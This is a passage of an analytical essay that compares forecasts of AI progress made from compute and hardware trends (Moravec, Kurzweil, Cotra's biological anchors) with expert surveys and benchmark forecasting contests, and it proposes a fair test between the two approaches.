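The estimate rose a hundredfold, and the expected date moved back by about 40 years. Other reasonable methods give even more varied estimates. In the published commentary on the 1998 paper, Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would make the requirement 10 to 100 times smaller. (Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small, apparently meaning too large.) Sandberg also tried counting signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got $10^{16}$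 per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Such large errors matter less than one might expect, because the price of computing falls exponentially. If computing power per dollar doubles every $T$ years, underestimating the requirement by a factor $F$ delays the date by

$$\Delta t = T \log_2 F$$

A hundredfold error shifts the forecast by about seven years if computing power doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, or by 13 years if it doubles every two. The full range from $10^{12}$ to $10^{16}$ corresponds to a difference of 13 or 27 years.

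Moravec also checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did work equivalent to about $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions per second, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain could apply itself to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate, so the check adds very little support for his figure.

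### Scoring the hardware forecasts

In 1978, Moravec forecast that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s by about 1988, each running at just under 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). By his own later account, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so a million dollars bought about 1,000 MIPS. His forecast was too high by a factor of about 1,000, partly because he had assumed prices would fall a hundredfold in the first five years alone.

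His later forecasts did much better. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach $10^{13}$ operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech passed that level by 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers costing about $6 million. In 2017 Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 gaming card, could do about $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second, well below the $10,000 limit he had forecast for 2020 to 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090 reached about $10^{14}$ in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money.

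These comparisons make Moravec's forecast look somewhat better than it was. They leave out the rest of the computer. Also, a graphics card reaches such speeds only on highly parallel work, whereas he measured speed with a mixture of ordinary programs. An ordinary desktop processor is still far short of $10^{14}$. He also expected a brain-like computer to need 100 million megabytes of memory, because computers had always had roughly one megabyte per MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less.

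The hardware forecast was nevertheless good for one made 27 years ahead. The forecast of capability is harder to judge. In December 2026 AI systems can finish many software projects that would take a skilled person a day, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge has used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but robots still struggle with ordinary housework. Moravec pictured human skills as a landscape that a rising flood would cover, with theorem proving and chess in the foothills and hand-eye coordination and social interaction among the peaks. He was mostly right about the order, except that computers learned to hold a conversation before robots could reliably make a bed. He expected the flood to cover the peaks by about 2048, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

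He was less accurate about how machines would become intelligent. He expected a growing robot industry to develop intelligence in stages, roughly as evolution had, and thought robots would perceive and move about as well as lizards by 2010. Language models instead learned from text, without bodies.

### Training on the brain-sized computer

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a finished mind, not to train one. The DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model shows how different these are. It has 37 billion active connections, each needing about two operations per token, so producing one token takes about 74 billion operations. Even Moravec's first estimate of $10^{12}$ operations per second would be enough for 13 tokens a second, which is faster than people speak. At one byte per connection, the model's weights take up less than 1% of the memory he thought a brain needed.

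Pretraining the model took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. On a computer doing $10^{14}$ per second, that would take

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{10^{14}} = 3.3 \times 10^{10}\ \text{seconds} \approx 1{,}000\ \text{years}$$

So knowing when a cheap brain-sized computer will arrive doesn't help much in predicting when anybody can create a mind to run on it. Moravec came close to seeing this in 1998. He wrote that factories might train robots on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the computers inside them, then copy the results into each robot. A supercomputer that fast would take about a year to pretrain DeepSeek's model. But Moravec left training out of his estimate, and he did not ask how many examples it would need or where they would come from.

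### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec also had to explain why AI had disappointed people while computers improved so much. He answered that AI researchers had not received the extra computing power. General computer power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributes this to money. Military funding after Sputnik gave AI researchers access to $10 million machines in the mid-1960s. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Budgets per machine fell as fast as prices because more researchers were sharing less money. Moravec adds that many researchers also stayed with small machines out of habit, or because they agreed with McCarthy that small machines should have been enough.

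After 1990 machines could hardly get cheaper, so researchers began to benefit from faster ones. A typical AI program ran at 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and programs became much better at reading text, recognising speech and driving. Computer chess was the main exception to the earlier plateau. It had improved throughout because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

A forecaster who followed the national trend in computing power would therefore have been far too optimistic about AI in 1980. The forecast should have counted only the computing power that AI researchers could afford and use. Even that figure can mislead, because some expensive machines were of little use to them. Moravec spent part of 1992 trying to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and got at most about 40 MIPS from it, while the workstation on his desk gave him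 20.

### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one. If it depended on the typical computer, a government could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

Moravec replied with a small model. Suppose 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and have a computer that costs the same and provides 100 MIPS. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, each researcher will have the $10^8$ MIPS needed for human-level AI in year 20. With the same budget, ten researchers could each have a $10 million computer and reach that level in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, since much of the work was trial and error. He had begun by assuming that computing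 power sets the pace of AI, and in this reply he added researchers' labour as a second necessary input.

Hanson's other objection is more damaging. Moravec's examples of steady progress were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computer speed limited progress there. They had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to help with those.

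This is another form of the selection problem from the previous section, because a sample of fields limited by computer speed will always make speed look decisive. Moravec replied that intelligence needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got enormous computing power.

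Cyc supports Hanson's view, since faster computers did not supply the common sense the system lacked. Language models partly support Moravec's view, since they used computing power to extract knowledge from text. But they also needed the text, which a forecast based only on processor speed did not account for.

Another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody would spend $20–40 million to get human-level AI sooner. Moravec answered that it would cost at least hundreds of millions and that too few people saw the need. He preferred to wait for cheap computers and expected AI "around 2020". His answer was sensible in 1998, but it didn't consider that early success might attract money. Leading developers now spend billions of dollars on computing, so they haven't had to wait for a $1,000 machine.

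### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this kind of forecast famous. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to estimate the brain's speed at $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 and machines to match human intelligence by 2029. His essay *Turing's Prophecy* illustrates the growth in computing power with the legend of the inventor of chess. The inventor asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on, for a total of 18 million trillion grains.

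Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic. The RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card from 2020, did about $3 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second, or $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ with the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use, which is roughly 170 to 670 times slower than he had forecast. His date for human-level AI may turn out to be more accurate than his date for the hardware. He based his forecast on the price of computing and the speed of the brain, and expected much of the software to come from studying the brain in detail. He left out the compute and data needed for training, and the growth in spending that made up for slower chips.

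Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, read Kurzweil's book and reached a similar date. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he said he had expected computing power and the amount of data in the world to grow exponentially for decades. He had reasoned that this growth would increase the value of methods that could use large amounts of both, so people would look for them. He had also thought that by the 2020s a program could train on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

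Of the forecasts in this section, Legg's comes closest to describing what happened, because it includes training data and a reason to expect new methods. But he gave this explanation after language models had succeeded, and he had no measurement of how much compute or data was enough. He now puts the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (Digg, November 2026). Minimal AGI means roughly a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, an easier target than matching the best experts. Legg has kept nearly the same date for 15 years, but his forecast has not yet come due.

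### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report forecasting when "transformative AI" would arrive, based mainly on training compute. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* gives the report's results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system and took a weighted average of several answers, the "anchors". One was the computing done by the brains of all animals over evolutionary history. Others started from a network about as powerful as the human brain and varied how long a task it had to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Cotra then estimated when somebody would be able to afford the training run. The amount available each year was

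$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

As Scott Alexander recounts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated that it improved by 200% a year.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She lowered that rate because she thought progress on a simple benchmark would overstate progress towards transformative AI. But matching AlexNet was an easy target by then, and progress on harder ones was faster. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other input to her forecast.

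Alexander says the forecast has to span about twelve orders of magnitude, and that Cotra's figures implied effective compute would grow 3.6-fold per year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. If growth were constant, the two rates would give very different times to cover that span.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow $10^{12}$-fold |
|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as forecast | 22 |
| 8.3-fold, with only algorithmic efficiency corrected | 13 |
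| 10.7-fold, as later measured | 12 |

This is a simplification, since Cotra expected growth to slow once spending became very large, but it explains why one wrong rate mattered more than the choice of anchor. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the requirement would add about two years. According to Alexander, removing every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the result.

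Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. The 2030 result does not count as a successful forecast, because Crox used data from after 2020 and nobody has yet confirmed the model's estimate of how much compute is enough. The factor of 3.0 is also uncertain, since part of it may come from better training data or methods that help more as models grow.

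The biological anchors treated data mainly as something that takes compute to process, and did not model whether enough suitable data would exist. They also left out longer training runs and the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the broader criticism that the forecast was too confident because Cotra had used single values for uncertain quantities such as algorithmic progress. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

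### Yudkowsky's objection to brain comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, argued that the whole approach was unsound. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters. In it, the date of human-level AI depends on the computing power available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. If $C(t)$ is the power available at time $t$ and $K(t)$ is the state of knowledge, AI arrives when

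$$C(t) \ge R\big(K(t)\big)$$

where $R$ is the requirement. Forecasters can extrapolate $C$, but Yudkowsky thought that $K$ was much harder to measure and that people knew almost nothing about $R$. The brain gives one example of a working design, made by a process that knew nothing. Engineers might need far less computing power, or far more if they understood little.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons why a good design could need less computing power than the brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip could do faster in sequence. The brain also uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computing, which suggests that evolution did not find an efficient design. These are good reasons to think such a design is possible, but we can't use them to predict when people will learn to build one.

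The dialogue is unfair to Moravec in one respect. Its imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI in about 2010, but in *Mind Children* the real Moravec gave that date for a supercomputer with enough power. He expected human equivalence in about 40 years, around 2028. The basic objection still applies to him, because he had no measure of $K$ and took $R$ from the brain, leaving out training.

It applies less well to Cotra, who tried to measure knowledge by how quickly better algorithms cut the compute required. Alexander's main reply to Yudkowsky is that this worked. Yudkowsky had expected a change of method that no such measure could capture, and Alexander sees none so far. Reasoning models changed how quickly AI learned to do longer tasks, but Alexander does not think they were such a new paradigm. This reply is weaker because Cotra's measure gave a badly wrong rate and because the $R$ in the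 formula remains a guess until somebody builds the system.

Yudkowsky was closer on the date. He expected AI before the 2050s, either because existing methods would succeed sooner or because people would find better ones, and had made a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030. Defenders of the anchors reply that brain comparisons are useful as bounds. If a known method would work with some enormous amount of compute, AI should arrive roughly by the time that much compute becomes affordable, and better ideas can only bring the date forward. But this defence fits the largest anchors better than the headline result, since Cotra presented 2052 as the date by which the chance reached 50%, not as a latest date.

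## Input-based forecasts compared with expert judgement

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, whether they are based on when computers will match the brain's processing power or on expert opinion, because the event has not happened. Forecasts of test scores and narrower milestones can be checked within a few years, so they give a better idea of which method is more accurate.

### Surveys of AI researchers

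The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. It has also asked some of them when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined answers imply a 50% chance of each outcome, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

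| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns describe nearly the same event, but their dates are 69 to 104 years apart. The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, researchers who named a year for a given probability put the event 17 years away, and those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. By comparison, a tenfold error in the compute requirement would have moved Cotra's biological-anchors forecast by about two years.

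The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the single year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers seem to have reacted to these systems rather than foreseen them. Forecasts for individual milestones also shifted. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, gives 2034 as the date for an AI-written bestseller, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey.

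One of the milestones has arguably been met already. In 2023 researchers expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a famous open problem in mathematics such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Levent Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026, and the Lean community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The milestone may not strictly count as met, because the survey required the AI to work without further human input and Alpöge describes guiding the approach, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Even so, 2050 now looks about two decades too late. This is one striking case out of 39 milestones, and a fair score would have to cover them all.

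The surveys don't measure judgements about ideas alone, because researchers also know about inputs. The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), included questions on how hardware and other inputs affect progress. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. Their answers varied widely, and so many said 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

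### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. The tests included MATH, a set of competition problems that require a worked-out answer, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results.

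| Test | Predicted for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |

The forecasters had considered both results very unlikely. Their forecasts were more accurate on the other two tests, though they underestimated progress on recognising actions in video and overestimated progress on images altered to fool the program.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google released on the day the question closed. Steinhardt later gave the previous best score as 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been nearly six points too high instead of 38 points too low. The timing was bad luck, but the forecasters had also been too cautious about the following years. They had predicted 21% for June 2023, when the actual score was 69.6%. They had predicted 52% for June 2025,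 but DeepSeek-R1 had reached 97.3% on a sample of 500 MATH problems by January of that year.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, but his evidence was anecdotal. He had thought the contest's forecasts for MATH were aggressive.

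An input-based forecast for the same test did even worse. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, which introduced the test in 2021, Dan Hendrycks, Steinhardt and colleagues extended the trend in scores with model size and concluded that a model would need about $10^{35}$ weights to reach 40%. A year later, Minerva passed 50% with 540 billion, fewer by a factor of more than $10^{23}$. The extrapolation held the method fixed, whereas Minerva combined an increase in one input, mathematical training text, with two ideas. It wrote out its reasoning step by step and took the most common of many answers.

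### Forecasters who had learned from the first miss

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within his expectations. He had reasoned partly from inputs, adding up likely gains from larger models, more mathematical text and better step-by-step reasoning. He correctly expected larger scale to bring most of the improvement on MMLU. But he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data, and some of his errors cancelled out.

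Steinhardt ranked the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus about level with himself. He put the AI experts in a 2022 tournament below them, then the tournament's superforecasters (generalists with strong records), and Hypermind last. This ranking is weak evidence, since it covers two tests and he was judging himself. The tournament's questions were also about 2024 and 2030 instead of 2023, so he had to compare its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. The 2024 results were consistent with his ranking of the experts above the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

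Forecasters did better in a later survey. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the results.

| Test | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
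| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human baseline 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the average error was about ten points. These were unusual forecasters, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030, and several had explained their answers by extending trends. The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath also depended heavily on timing. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in December 2024, which, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before o3. The forecasters did much worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

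Other experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter, although later problems may be harder. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI would complete that year, which the forecaster thought clearly too low by early March.

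### Predicting GPT-4's loss

The best-known success for input-based forecasting is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company describes fitting the curve

$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

to smaller models trained in the same way, where $C$ is training compute and $c$ is the error that no amount of compute would remove. None of these models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss on a body of computer code came out very close to it.

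OpenAI's prediction was far harder to get right than the AlexNet team's undated prediction that results would improve with faster chips. But OpenAI knew exactly which method it would use and how much compute and data. An outside forecaster in 2020 would have had to predict all three as well.

The amount of compute has itself been fairly predictable. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues measured growth of about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of 4.4-fold a year between then and May 2024, though the 90% range is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. A forecaster who extended the 2022 trend would have been about right for those two years.

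### Why particular abilities are harder to predict

Loss is an average over a great many predictions, so surprises in one part of the text tend to cancel out those in another. An ability may depend on only a tiny fraction of that text, so a model could get much better at geometry, for example, with hardly any effect on its average error.

Many tests also give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a forecaster expects a model to get each step right 90% of the time when the true figure is 93%. The predicted success rate is $0.90^{20} \approx 12\%$ and the actual rate is $0.93^{20} \approx 23\%$, so a small error in the accuracy per step makes the predicted score almost half the actual one. The score also depends on how people use the model. Loss is usually measured in one fixed way, but Minerva could be run so that it wrote out its reasoning and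 produced several answers, with the most common one chosen.

OpenAI also tried to predict abilities. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. On another task, judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

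Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) was an early attempt to predict test scores from loss. Finnveden took the loss that OpenAI had reported for each version of GPT-3, plotted the model's scores on a range of tests against that loss, and extended the trends to larger models. He then used a scaling law to estimate the model size and amount of data needed to reach each loss. The forecasts depended on the choice of curve, because an S-shaped curve begins to flatten well before a test's maximum score, whereas a straight line keeps rising until it gets there.

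In 2023 Finnveden checked GPT-4 against curves fitted to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Only four of the tests had comparable scores. GPT-4 did better than predicted on school science questions, worse on two language tests, and about as predicted on everyday common sense. Its average was on the trend, but Finnveden had expected better methods to put it above the trend, so the forecast may still have been slightly off. The comparison also relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute.

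The curves were less reliable for predicting how much compute a given score would require. Finnveden first used the Kaplan rule, which the Chinchilla rule replaced in 2022. One reader of *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, a follow-up to the original essay, estimated by eye that a score requiring $10^{27}$ FLOP under the old rule would require only $10^{25}$ under the new one. If compute grows fourfold per year, a hundredfold error shifts a forecast by a little over three years.

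David Owen of Epoch AI measured the errors more systematically in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He predicted the scores of models trained with ten times more compute than the models used to fit his forecasts. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a large group of tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) also found that some tasks were much more predictable than others from the same collection.

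Comparing Owen's 6-point error with the 2025 survey's 10-point average error is unfair to the people surveyed. They had to predict results on individual tests, for which Owen's error was 18 points, and nobody told them how much compute future models would use. However, Owen's errors come from a broader set of tests.

### Wissner-Gross's forecast about examinations

In his 2016 comparison of datasets and algorithms, published on Edge, Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms and hardware of the time might be enough for machines to pass standardised human examinations "in a few years", given the right text to train on. He thought the same might be true of long creative writing and even the Turing test.

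GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in early 2023, so his forecast of the outcome was good, though "might" and "a few years" allowed for a wide range of outcomes. His account of what was missing was less accurate. The most important text was ordinary web pages, which were already plentiful, rather than a special collection of examinations. The transformer did not appear until 2017. If training compute followed Epoch AI's trend of 4.1-fold growth per year, it grew about 20,000-fold between 2016 and 2023, so the computing power he thought sufficient fell far short of what GPT-4 used.

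Researchers were off by only three or four years on a similar task. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, they expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. That error is much smaller than the apparent error on unsolved mathematics. Wissner-Gross's forecast is too vague to tell whether it was more accurate than theirs.

### What compute explains in 809 models

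Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked back at 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They tried to separate the effect of compute from progress shared by the whole field and from advantages of particular companies. Their formula is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = k + 0.79\,\log_{10} C + s + d + m$$

where $P$ is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after a correction for guessing. The term $s$ depends on the release period, $d$ on the developer, and $m$ is whatever remains for the individual model. With everything else equal, ten times more compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%, and a score of 90% to about 95%.

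Compute alone explained 32% of the variation across all the models, and compute, release period and developer together explained 53%. Among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th, after allowing for developer and date. With that spread, the formula implies that a model with a predicted score of 50% could easily score anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Some developers also did much better than others with the same compute. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek had an estimated 2.3-fold advantage and Microsoft one of about 60-fold. Microsoft trained many of its small models on synthetic text, so these advantages reflect data as well as ideas.

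Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare the best model in their data for the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best for the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The left side of the formula is 2.5 higher for GPT-4.5.

| Source of the change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| Difference between developers | +0.3 |
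| Individual models | −1.3 |

(The contributions add up to 2.6 because of rounding.) By this estimate, compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much compute the frontier needed. Llama 2 came out four months after GPT-4 and was much weaker, so it was never the best model. In the study, compute grows about 5,000-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, while the usual trend would give only about tenfold. GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside guess. If the true figure were ten times lower, the contribution of compute would fall to 2.1, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such guesses and still found that scale dominated, but that version leaves out many of the leading models. They also excluded reasoning models from the main analysis because they had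 no figures for the compute those models use when answering.

### If compute grows more slowly

Forecasters can also use inputs to estimate what would happen if the trend in one of them changed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) do this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* for the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

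In their model, the growth rate of the horizon, $g_Y$, depends on the growth of training compute, $g_C$, and of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$. Algorithms in turn improve in proportion to the growth of compute for experiments, $g_E$:

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A), \qquad g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Here $\gamma$ is how strongly the horizon responds to compute, $\lambda$ is how much experiments help, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate $g$, then

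$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Adding researchers' labour to the model changes this only slightly, to a fall of about 45%.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability would take seven years longer than the simple trend suggests. The delays are longest for the hardest goals because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

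A partial test compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose methods hardly vary. With ten times the compute, models could complete tasks nearly three times as long, and the trend was similar in both families. The gains were somewhat smaller for the largest models, and if that pattern is real, the delays would be longer.

This supports the claim that the horizon responds to training compute, but not the claim that algorithms depend only on compute for experiments. From 2019 to 2025 compute and the horizon both grew exponentially, as did OpenAI's staff for at least part of that time, so the historical trend can't show which caused which. The model also assumes that AI can't speed up research enough to make up for slower compute growth. A real slowdown in compute growth would be the best test, but none occurred during the period studied.

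### Better models without much more training compute

The strongest evidence against forecasting from training compute alone is that AI capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks this is probably due to better data. GPT-5 even used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a forecaster who ranked the two by compute would have wrongly expected GPT-5 to be less capable.

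Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold per year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. If training compute grows 4.1-fold per year, compute would account for about 38% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, or between 27% and 67% across that range. That share is hard to reconcile with the 80–90% that Mertens and colleagues give for the frontier. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI tries to count reasoning training. Mertens and colleagues also counted the advantages of particular companies separately from shared progress, which they found was worth only a little over threefold per year.

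Input-based forecasters can partly answer this by pointing out that developers also use compute for experiments, for writing synthetic text and for answering questions, none of which appears in the figure for a single training run. Whitfill and colleagues count the compute used for experiments for this reason. Total compute may therefore have remained a useful guide after the size of the largest run stopped being one. But forecasters who choose which compute to count only after seeing the results can explain almost any outcome.

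### A fair test

Nobody appears to have fairly compared input-based forecasts with expert judgement. Existing forecasts cover different outcomes and dates, and participants in the surveys and contests could look at trends in compute. The closest match is the MATH benchmark, where the Hypermind crowd's forecast was far too low and the extrapolation from model size was even lower. On broad averages of many tests, formulas based on compute have done well when given the right compute figure. Neither result is strong evidence of which approach is better in general.

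A proper comparison would begin with a list of perhaps 100 outcomes, drawn at random from new and existing tests so that nobody could pick the ones that suit a method. It would include some practical outcomes, such as revenue or the share of real software bugs that AI fixes. Four kinds of forecaster would then predict each outcome one, two and four years ahead:

- a published formula that uses only compute, data and model size, and has to forecast those inputs itself
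- experts who receive descriptions of new methods and small-scale results, but no figures on inputs
- experts who receive both
- a simple extension of each test's past scores, as a baseline

The experts without input figures would still know roughly how fast compute has grown, so the separation could never be complete, but comparing the second and third groups would show whether detailed figures help. The organisers could also rerun the formula later with the actual inputs. If it then did much better, its main weakness would have been predicting the inputs. Otherwise, the main weakness would have been the link from inputs to abilities.

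Everyone would give a full range of probabilities. If $F(x)$ is the probability a forecaster gives to a score of $x$ or less, and $y$ is the actual score, a suitable penalty is

$$\int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx$$

where the term in brackets is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. For a forecaster who names a single number with certainty, the penalty is simply the size of the error. A forecaster who was unsure and said so would lose less for a bad miss. Averaging each test's best score over three months would also stop one release, like Minerva's, from deciding the result in a day.

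Even 100 tests would provide less evidence than they seem to, because one strong new model can raise most of the scores at once, so the organisers would have to repeat the exercise for several years. A quicker version could give a formula only the data available in 2021 and score its forecasts on the original contest, but whoever chose the formula would already know that MATH scores later jumped.
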